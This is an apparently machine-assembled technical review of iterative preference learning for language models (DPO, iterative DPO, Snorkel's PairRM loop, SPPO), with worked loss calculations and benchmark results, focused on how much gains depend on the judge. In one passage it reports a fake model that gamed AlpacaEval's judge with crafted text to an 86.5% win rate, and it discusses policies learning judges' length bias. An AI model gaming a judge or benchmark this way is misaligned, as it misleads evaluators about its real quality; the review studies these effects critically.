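# Iterative data generation with preference learning for language models, and its dependence on external judges

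## How the loop works and what the judge does in it

Iterative preference learning trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, something decides which is better, and a training step makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable. The updated model then answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats. Developers use the method late in development, when the model can already answer questions and the aim is to make its answers more useful to readers. The model under training is called the *policy*, one pass through the cycle is a *round* (papers usually write "iteration"), and whatever decides between the responses is the *judge*.

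The policy produces the candidate texts, but the judge has to supply the information about which are better, because the texts themselves don't include it. In the best-known versions of the method, the judge is a separately trained scoring model or a stronger language model such as GPT-4, so readers have to ask how much of the improvement comes from the loop and how much from the judge.

### From comparisons to a training loss

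Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) of web text. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, added two more stages, which were training a reward model on compared responses and then using reinforcement learning against that reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives rough sizes of 10,000 examples for SFT, 100,000 prompts for the reward model, and another 100,000 for reinforcement learning. (The InstructGPT paper itself used about 33,000 and 31,000 for the last two.) In the final stage the model writes a response and then receives a rating for it, so the recipe has included judging a model's own new text from the start.

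The unit of data in the reward-model stage is the *preference pair*: one prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. To learn from such pairs, researchers need some assumption about how quality turns into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

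$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$.

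Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy $\pi$ whose responses score highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

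Running this optimisation means juggling several large models and sampling from the policy throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact: the penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

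Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the equation also runs backwards. Take logarithms, solve for the reward, and the result is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Now let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy in training, and write $\rho(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives a response, divided by the probability the reference model gives it. Putting the logarithm of this ratio (the log-ratio) into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, which training averages over all pairs:

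$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho(x,y_l)\big)$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(x,y)$ is the *implicit reward*. It measures how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model, and it lets a policy trained with DPO also score responses.

DPO does away with the separate reward model and reinforcement learning, but it still needs a judge, because one response in each pair must be marked as chosen before training. In the original pipeline, people did the marking.

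### One update in numbers

Here $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy starts training as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. The implied preference probability is therefore 0.5, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gave it, and the rejected one about 0.37 times. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a difference of 0.3, so the preference probability is $\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.574, and the loss has fallen to about 0.554.

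That is a small fall for a large change in the policy. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown twentyfold, but the preference probability has risen only from 0.5 to 0.574. For it to reach 0.9, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22.

The next gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. The sigmoid factor has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.426 because the policy already orders this pair correctly and has less to learn from it.

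If the judge mislabels the pair, the two responses swap places in the formula, and the update makes the worse response more probable and the better one less probable. The loss is then about 0.854, and the sigmoid weight is 0.574 instead of 0.426, because the policy's ranking disagrees with the label. The policy ranks this pair correctly, so the wrong label produces an update about a third stronger than the right label would. The loss would be the same if the label were right and the policy had misordered the pair by the same margin.

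The judge's random mistakes partly cancel out. All pairs carry the same weight in the first training step, so if 30% of the labels are wrong at random, on otherwise similar pairs, the net update is 40% of what correct labels would give. Consistent mistakes, such as favouring longer answers, do not cancel out, and the policy learns them like any other preference.

### One round, step by step

A typical round of iterative DPO goes like this:

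1. Take a batch of prompts that no earlier round has used. They need no responses attached.
2. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the current policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Have the judge score or compare them.
4. Keep the best and the worst response to each prompt as a preference pair.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Make the updated policy the new reference model, and return to the first step with unused prompts.

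Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe nearly this procedure, with the prompts split into separate parts, one for each round. Other groups vary almost every step. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, draw two responses per prompt, so the judge makes one choice. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, draw eight. A judge that scores one response at a time then reads eight responses per prompt, while a judge that can only compare pairs would need up to 28 comparisons.

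The reset in the last step is common but not universal. Kim, Lee and colleagues reset the reference model each round, whereas Yang and colleagues keep the original SFT model as the reference throughout. A reset returns all log-ratios to zero, so each round starts at a loss of 0.693, and the penalty limits only how far the policy moves from the previous round's model. Over several rounds, the policy can therefore move far from the SFT model. With a fixed reference, the penalty applies to the total change from the SFT model.

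Groups also differ on whether to keep old pairs. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to running such a loop with open tools, adds each new batch to the data collected so far.

Rounds can also be as short as one training step. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, a method by Guo and colleagues in which the policy writes two responses at every step and a prompted language model immediately picks one. The loop predates AI judges, and its rounds can be much longer. Yang and colleagues recount that Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude models were trained repeatedly on human comparisons that arrived in weekly batches.

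Whatever the length of the round, the goal is to train on text sampled from the current policy, called *on-policy* text. Large batches are only approximately on-policy, because the policy changes during the round while the responses stay the same.

### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

DPO in its original form is *offline*, meaning that the preference pairs are fixed before training starts. In open research, these pairs usually come from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B, answered each prompt, producing about 256,000 responses. GPT-4 then rated the four responses to each prompt together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score.

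Most people train on a simplified version, in which the response with the highest overall score is labeled "chosen" and one picked at random from the other three is labeled "rejected".

GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, with no human raters, but papers that use the dataset often call its labels "gold" or "ground truth". Kim, Lee and colleagues, for example, present their method as needing only a little human-labelled data, yet the 2,000 labelled pairs they start from are UltraFeedback pairs. A method can therefore start from GPT-4's ratings even if it doesn't use GPT-4 inside its loop. Iterative methods mostly take only the prompts from UltraFeedback and use the policy to generate the responses.

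They do so because a fixed set of responses stops resembling what the policy writes. If the pairs contrast courteous answers with rude ones, the policy soon stops writing rude answers, and further training on the same pairs does not address the errors it still makes, such as invented references. In UltraFeedback the mismatch exists from the first step, since other models wrote the responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes this as a problem of offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains on one distribution of text but produces its own in deployment, and performance can suffer where the two differ. The mismatch can affect the judge too. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that, as the policy changes, a reward model fixed in advance scores text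 that is less and less like its training data.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) give some theoretical support for preferring fresh samples in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Their analysis uses *coverage*, a number $C$ that is large when the sampling policy seldom writes the text that would reveal what the ideal policy looks like. A learner restricted to samples from the starting policy needs, in the worst case, on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reduce its error to $\varepsilon$. An on-policy learner needs about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Its first $C$ or so comparisons move it somewhat closer to the target, which makes its own samples more informative, so the next batch moves it closer still. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, $C$ is multiplied by 10,000 in the first case and by about 4.6 in the second.

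The result holds for a simplified class of policies, with batches above a minimum size and labels that follow the true preference probabilities exactly. Because of that last assumption, the proof shows the benefit of fresh data only for a judge with no errors of its own.

In most experiments, fresh data helps. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that online methods generally beat offline ones at the same KL distance from the SFT model. But *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) notes that some groups had found online training important, while others had found offline or even purely supervised methods sufficient.

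Many of these comparisons change the judge along with the source of the text, for example when GPT-4 labels the offline pairs and a reward model labels the fresh ones. A gain that seems to come from the new data may then come from the new judge. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) avoids this problem by relabelling UltraFeedback with PairRM, the reward model that also labels its fresh samples.

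### External, larger, better

A judge can be external to the policy, larger than it, or better at judging, and none of these properties implies the others. A judge is *external* if it is not the policy and is not updated with it. It is *larger* if it has more parameters. It is *better at judging* if its labels agree more often with some standard, such as a majority of people or a known correct answer. Discussions of the judge tend to conflate the three, perhaps because GPT-4 is usually assumed to have all three when it judges a seven-billion-parameter model.

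Zhang and colleagues tested an external judge that was no larger than the policy. Their policies were two small open models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. For each, they built a judge by adding one output layer to the same SFT checkpoint, then trained it on the same data that offline DPO received. On responses sampled during training, this judge picked the better one more accurately than the policy's implicit reward did. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model defined which response was better, so the standard was artificial. The judge had no advantage in size or data, but it was a separate model whose only task was judging.

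Larger reward models do better in some comparisons, but not in proportion to their size. The reward model that Cui and colleagues trained partly on UltraFeedback has 13 billion parameters, while Meta's reward model for Llama 2 has 70 billion. On held-out human preferences, Meta's model scored one point higher on a helpfulness dataset (72.0% against 71.0%), 1.5 points higher on summaries and 6.3 points higher on posts from a discussion forum.

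A model can misjudge answers to a problem even when it can solve the problem itself. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 cases, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was shown misled it. With the same model, prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3, though ten questions is a tiny sample.

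How the judge is asked therefore matters. Zheng and colleagues distinguish comparing two answers, grading a single answer, and grading against a reference. Grading single answers takes less computation when there are many candidates, but it can miss small differences between two good ones. Cui and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained reward models on two kinds of GPT-4 rating. Training on detailed scores, given with all four responses in view, produced 65.2% accuracy on a set of human comparisons, and training on single overall scores, given one response at a time, produced 62.0%. Either the finer criteria or the side-by-side view could explain the gap.

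Comparing judges also requires a standard, and human judgment is a loose one because people often disagree. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another, and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Ties counted as a third possible verdict, so guessing would have scored 33%. Zheng and colleagues report agreement above 80% between GPT-4 and people, about the same as between two people. The two studies used different questions and counted agreement differently, so the gap between 60% and 80% is weak evidence about GPT-4 itself. Both found that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another.

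*JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, sorts language-model judges into prompted, fine-tuned and multi-agent ones, with reward models as a class apart. For the training loop a different division is more useful, by whether the judge stands outside the policy:

| Judge | External? | What it returns | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | yes | a choice between responses | annotators' time, in every round |
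| Reward model | yes | a score for one response, or a comparison of two | a large set of preference data to train on |
| Another language model, prompted | yes | a choice or a rating, often with reasons | access to a capable model |
| The policy, prompted to rate its own responses | no | a rating | a policy already good enough to grade |
| The policy's own probabilities | no | the implicit reward | some preference training to begin with |

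### How researchers score the result

Most of the results in this field come from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. The model under test and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every prompt. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, and GPT-4 Turbo against itself scores 50% by construction.

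The raw win rate is known to favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate fell from 50% to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible, and rose to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, how hard the prompt is for the opponent, and the difference in length between the two answers. They then set the length difference to zero and average the predictions over the 805 prompts to get the *length-controlled* (LC) win rate.

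With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same two instructions. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression behind the correction can estimate the effect of length only if a model writes both long and short answers, and that AlpacaEval does not check whether it does. Things other than length can also sway the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a fake model returned the same specially crafted text for every prompt and reached an LC win rate of 86.5%.

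The second benchmark, MT-Bench, comes from Zheng and colleagues. It has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up turn. Papers usually report GPT-4's average grade for the answers, out of ten. Both benchmarks therefore measure a GPT-4 model's judgments of the answers. When a GPT-4 model also served as the judge in training, a higher score partly means that the policy has learned that judge's preferences.

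Scores from different papers are mostly not comparable, because the starting model alone can outweigh every other difference. Tsai and colleagues ran the same three-round procedure on two models, under the same judge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from an LC win rate of 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 went from 6.8% to 18.4%. The gains were similar in size, but Mistral finished well below where Llama began. Ranking methods by final score would therefore largely reflect which models they started from.

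The opponent affects the win rate as much. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and Llama 2 13B Chat won 81.1% of the time against it. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo, against which the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has a raw win rate of 15.8%. Tsai and colleagues changed the opponent again, to GPT-4o, which was also their judge, so even their starting scores don't match those on the public leaderboard.

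Cui and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and three people judge the same 266 comparisons, taking the majority vote of the three people. Some of these comparisons used prompts from UltraChat, a set of general conversation prompts, and compared the tuned model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On those, the tuned model won 61.0% of the time according to GPT-4, 73.5% according to Claude 3 Sonnet, and 46.3% according to the human majority.

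## Reward models trained beforehand as the judge: iterative DPO, Snorkel and SPPO

A group that can't pay annotators in every round can train a reward model once and use it in their place. The policy then changes from round to round while the reward model stays fixed. Several open systems from 2023 and 2024 work this way, and their developers stress how little they took from GPT-4 or similar models. That is true within the loop, but the reward model learned its preferences from pairs that people or other models had labelled.

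### What new comparisons add

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what a learner gains by collecting comparisons during training. Their objective is the one DPO solves, reward minus a KL penalty. To analyse it, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, that describe each response, with unknown weights $\theta$.

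Under Bradley-Terry, a comparison depends only on the difference $v = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$, so it carries information about $\theta$ only in the direction of $v$. The learner can keep a record of the directions it has covered and use it to measure how unsure it is about a new pair:

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} v v^\top, \qquad \text{uncertainty}(v) = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

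Suppose there are two features, courtesy and accuracy, and $\lambda = 1$. After 99 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of courtesy and are equal in accuracy, the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are 100 for courtesy and 1 for accuracy. The uncertainty about another such pair is 0.1. For a pair that differs only by one unit of accuracy, the uncertainty is still 1, and more comparisons of courtesy alone would not reduce it.

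A learner with a fixed dataset is limited to the kinds of responses the dataset covers. Xiong and colleagues prove that if the learner lowers the scores it is unsure of, it falls short of an ideal policy by at most a multiple of how uncertain it remains about that policy's responses. If the ideal responses are unlike anything in the data, the bound is too loose to be useful.

A learner that can ask for new comparisons doesn't need good data to begin with. In each round, it computes the best policy given the labels so far, which the paper calls the main agent. It then picks a second policy, the enhancer, whose responses differ from the main agent's in the directions of greatest uncertainty, within a limit on the KL divergence between the two. The judge compares the two policies' responses. Once the learner has sampled a direction, that direction stops being uncertain, so the learner can encounter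 large uncertainty only about $d$ times. After roughly $d \log d$ rounds, at least one round's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in total, ignoring logarithms and a constant that depends on the range of the rewards.

This theorem removes the need for coverage, but the amount of data needed still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for a fixed dataset. It therefore doesn't establish the faster learning that Kim, Yun and colleagues later derived.

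Nobody can compute the uncertainty exactly for a neural network, so practical systems use rough substitutes. Anthropic took the two responses from different stages of training, and Meta varied the sampling temperature. Another substitute is to sample several responses in each round and keep the best and the worst. This has some theoretical support, because the theory requires the enhancer to stay near the main agent, and the best of eight samples differs from an ordinary sample by a KL divergence of at most $\ln 8 - 7/8$, about 1.2. However, the systems in this section run only three rounds, far fewer than $d \log d$ for any realistic $d$.

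The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the true reward. When a frozen reward model is the judge, the theorem can guarantee at most a policy that this reward model would rate as nearly ideal.

### New labels against old ones

In the experiments, the preference labels used in training came from UltraRM-13B instead of human annotators. Cui and colleagues had trained this reward model partly on UltraFeedback. It also scored the finished policies. The policy model was the 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA, and the prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations.

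Offline DPO and its iterative version each used 77,000 labelled pairs. For the iterative version, 25,000 came from the offline set and 52,000 were new pairs collected over three rounds. Each new pair compared a response from the current policy with one from the starting model.

Xiong and colleagues also ran two methods that got no new labels from UltraRM. In both, they trained their own reward model on the fixed pairs, then used it to label newly generated text. The simpler method, rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), samples from the starting policy and keeps each response with a probability that depends on its reward, so that the kept responses resemble samples from the ideal policy. RSO rejects nearly all samples. If the typical response scores one point below the best and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the acceptance rate is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The multi-step version moves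 toward the ideal policy in stages. With eleven stages in this example, it would accept about 40% of samples at each stage.

| Method | New labels from UltraRM | UltraRM score, HH-RLHF prompts | UltraRM score, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | no | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | no | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | no | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 2.67 | 2.46 |

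Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 0.52 points on the first set of prompts, and multi-step RSO beat offline DPO by 0.44 without any new labels. By this measure, most of the improvement came from training a scorer on the old labels and applying it to new text. Longer answers don't explain the multi-step gain, because the multi-step and offline policies wrote responses of nearly equal average length (240 and 241).

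The new labels appeared to help more when GPT-4 was the judge than when UltraRM was. In GPT-4's comparisons with offline DPO on 100 prompts, iterative DPO scored 65% and multi-step RSO scored 57%, counting a tie as half a win. The difference is uncertain with so few prompts, but UltraRM isn't a neutral judge either, because the iterative policy trained on its labels.

A reward model can get more out of a dataset than DPO gets from the same pairs. Xiong and colleagues suspect this is because scoring text is easier to learn than writing it, so a scorer generalises further from a given number of labels. They still rank using a reward model below collecting fresh human feedback, because a frozen reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on.

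Xiong and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on 200,000 ChatGPT conversations, with UltraFeedback prompts and UltraRM again as the judge. After three rounds, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.17% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zephyr, which was trained from the same starting model with offline DPO on UltraFeedback's own labels, scores 13.1%. The iterative model's raw win rate was higher, at 30.49%, and Xiong and colleagues suspect this is because UltraRM tends to score long responses higher.

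The paper's introduction reports 34.79%, but that result also relied on a stronger reward model, a heavily filtered set of prompts, and extra prompts written by GPT-4.

### The same loop with another reward model

*RLHF Workflow*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, rebuilt the procedure around Llama 3 8B and a reward model of the same size. The group fine-tuned the policy from Meta's base model but started the reward model from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training.

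The group tried two mixtures of training data for the judge. The smaller one combined HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, a summarisation set and SHP, another public preference dataset. The larger one included every open preference dataset the group had collected, including several for mathematics, code and safety. The group also trained two kinds of judge, a reward model that scores a single response and a preference model that compares two and picks the better one.

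The group used the reward model even though the preference model was more accurate on reasoning questions, at 94.7% against 86.4% on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Scoring responses one at a time takes less computation than comparing them in pairs, and each round produced 320,000 responses to 20,000 prompts. A numerical score also makes it easy to subtract a penalty for length.

The group then ran three rounds of iterative DPO. It repeated the loop once with UltraRM-13B as the judge and once with its own judge plus a length penalty of 0.001 points per character. Arena-Hard, in the last column, uses a GPT-4 model to judge responses to 500 difficult user queries. This version does not correct for length.

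| Training | Judge in the loop | LC win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | none | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds | UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 |
| Three rounds | own 8B reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Three rounds | own 8B reward model, length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 |

The iterative loop scored almost nine points above offline DPO when the group used its own judge, but about two points below it with UltraRM. Changing the judge made a difference of 10.6 points, more than changing from offline to iterative training. The group's judge has 8 billion parameters and UltraRM has 13 billion, yet the smaller model scored 86.4% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with UltraRM's 62.4%.

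UltraRM's scores also correlated more strongly with response length. The average correlation was 0.19, against 0.06 for the group's own model, and the policy trained with UltraRM wrote responses 14% longer. The length penalty shortened responses by 42%, which raised the LC win rate by seven points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by the same amount.

The scores also change for reasons unrelated to training. The 31.3% model scores 37.2% under a different AlpacaEval configuration, which agrees better with human raters. The group found that it could also raise the standard LC score to 44.84%, but performance on academic tests then fell sharply, and it chose to release the lower-scoring model.

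### Snorkel's model and its small judge

In early 2024 Snorkel AI, a company that tunes models for business customers, released Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, which it trained with three rounds of the usual loop. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 writes five responses to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, picks the best and the worst for DPO.

PairRM takes the prompt and two responses together and outputs a number $s(y, y')$ for how much better the first response is. The logistic function turns that number into a probability that $y$ beats $y'$. To rank five responses, one averages each response's scores against all five. Unlike a reward model that gives each response a single score, a pairwise judge of this kind can rate A above B, B above C, and C above A.

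The finished model had a raw win rate of 30.22% on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from the starting model's 14.72%, and ranked third on the leaderboard at the time. Correcting for length changes these rates to 26.39% and 17.11%, which reduces the gain from 15.5 points to 9.3. The model's answers had grown from an average of 1,676 characters to 2,736. Snorkel AI warned that both GPT-4 Turbo and PairRM might prefer longer answers and that this could have helped the model's ranking.

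Snorkel says a small judge is practical because a ranking model is easier to build than a large set of well-written long answers. It says a business could train a ranker on its own experts' preferences and use it to steer a much larger model. Snorkel calls these rankers "teacher models", which fairly describes PairRM's role in the loop.

So who taught PairRM? The model's page, llm-blender's *PairRM-hf*, lists six datasets:

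- OpenAI's comparisons of summaries
- OpenAI's comparisons of answers from WebGPT, a model that searches the web
- a set of synthetic prompts and responses
- Anthropic's HH-RLHF
- conversations from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes
- UltraFeedback

Some of PairRM's training labels came from GPT-4, which rated every response in UltraFeedback, one of PairRM's training sets. Descriptions of PairRM usually leave this out. For example, a copy of its model card on the model-hosting site AlphaNeural credits PairRM's accuracy partly to "human preference annotation data", which describes the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena sets but not UltraFeedback.

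The same copy compares several judges on their agreement with reference preferences. On one group of tests, PairRM's overall agreement is 84.6%, compared with 83.7% for UltraRM and 88.7% for GPT-4. On another test, the figures are 59%, 56% and 64%, in the same order. These figures come from PairRM's developers, but they fit the result with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, which also suggests that a small judge with suitable training data can match a much larger one.

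### SPPO: training toward a win rate

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, kept most of Snorkel's set-up but changed the loss. They used the same starting model, the same prompts in the same three portions, five responses per prompt, and PairRM as the judge.

Their method, SPPO, gives up the idea that each response has a fixed score. What counts is how often a response beats the policy's other responses to the same prompt. Write $P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ for the probability that $y$ beats a response sampled from the current policy $\pi_t$. The new policy reweights the old one accordingly:

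$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

This has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO. The current policy replaces the reference model, the win rate replaces the reward, and $\eta$ replaces $1/\beta$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} = \eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \log Z(x)$$

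DPO gets rid of $Z(x)$ by subtracting one response's equation from another's. SPPO keeps the equations separate and puts the constant $\eta/2$ in place of $\log Z(x)$. It then samples $K$ responses, estimates each one's win rate as its average against all $K$, and trains the policy to fit the equation by least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

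A response that wins half its contests should keep its probability. One that wins more should gain, and one that wins less should lose.

"Self-play" here means that the policy's own responses compete against each other, with PairRM picking every winner. Repeating the exact update moves the average of all the rounds' policies toward a Nash equilibrium of this contest, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. This guarantee is weak for three rounds, and it applies to the average policy, while Wu and colleagues evaluate the policy from each round.

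### A worked example with three responses

In an example with $K = 3$ and $\eta = 1$, suppose the judge gives response A an 80% chance of beating B and a 90% chance of beating C, and gives B a 70% chance of beating C. Each response is also compared with itself, which counts as a win probability of one half.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Estimated win rate | Target log-ratio | Probability multiplied by |
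|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.733 | +0.233 | 1.26 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.467 | −0.033 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.300 | −0.200 | 0.82 |

If these were the only possible responses and all were equally likely, the true value of $\log Z$ would be 0.516, which is close to the constant 0.5. With 0.5, the multipliers average 1.016 instead of exactly 1.

Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000. The target log-ratio for A is then +233, and the constant is far from the true normaliser. No policy could meet such targets for all three responses. One pass over the data at a small learning rate probably doesn't come close to them, so the win rates mainly set the direction and relative strength of each push. At the start of a round, all log-ratios are zero, and the update pushes each response in proportion to its win rate minus one half, which is +0.233 for A, −0.033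 for B and −0.2 for C.

The paper also gives a second justification for the constant, which fits this reading better. The gradient of the squared loss resembles that of ordinary reinforcement learning with the win rate as the reward. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from the reward to reduce noise, and any constant can serve as the baseline.

### How the loss differs from DPO's

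DPO would take A and C from the example, mark A as chosen, and ignore how strongly the judge preferred it. In SPPO, the target depends on that strength and is close to zero for a narrow win.

The other difference is that DPO only looks at the gap between the two responses. Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected response, each divided by $\eta$, and suppose the judge is certain that the chosen one is better. The losses on the pair are then

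$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(a - b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(a - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b + \tfrac12\right)^2$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, the chosen response has become more probable and the rejected one less so. SPPO's loss is zero and DPO's is 0.313. With $a = -1$ and $b = -3$, both responses have become less probable. DPO's loss falls to 0.127 because the gap between $a$ and $b$ has doubled, while SPPO's rises to 8.5. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO behaved somewhat similarly, lowering the probability of the rejected response while barely changing that of the chosen one.

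To keep the comparison with DPO fair, Wu and colleagues trained SPPO in the main experiments on only the best and worst of the five responses, and used the other three as opponents when estimating win rates. The extra opponents mattered little. The third-round LC win rate was 28.53% when the estimates used all five responses and 28.26% when they used only the selected pair.

### Results under one judge

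All the trained models in the next table started from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and used PairRM as the judge. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is related to DPO but uses a squared loss on the gap between the two responses.

| Method | LC win rate, round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Average length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, Snorkel AI | – | – | 26.39 | 2,736 |
| Iterative DPO, Wu and colleagues | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | 2,189 |
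| Iterative IPO | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 2,163 |

The starting model scores 17.11%. The three methods with first-round results score within about a point of one another, so the choice of loss hardly matters at that stage. SPPO then keeps improving by smaller and smaller steps, while IPO declines from the second round and Wu and colleagues' version of iterative DPO falls in the third.

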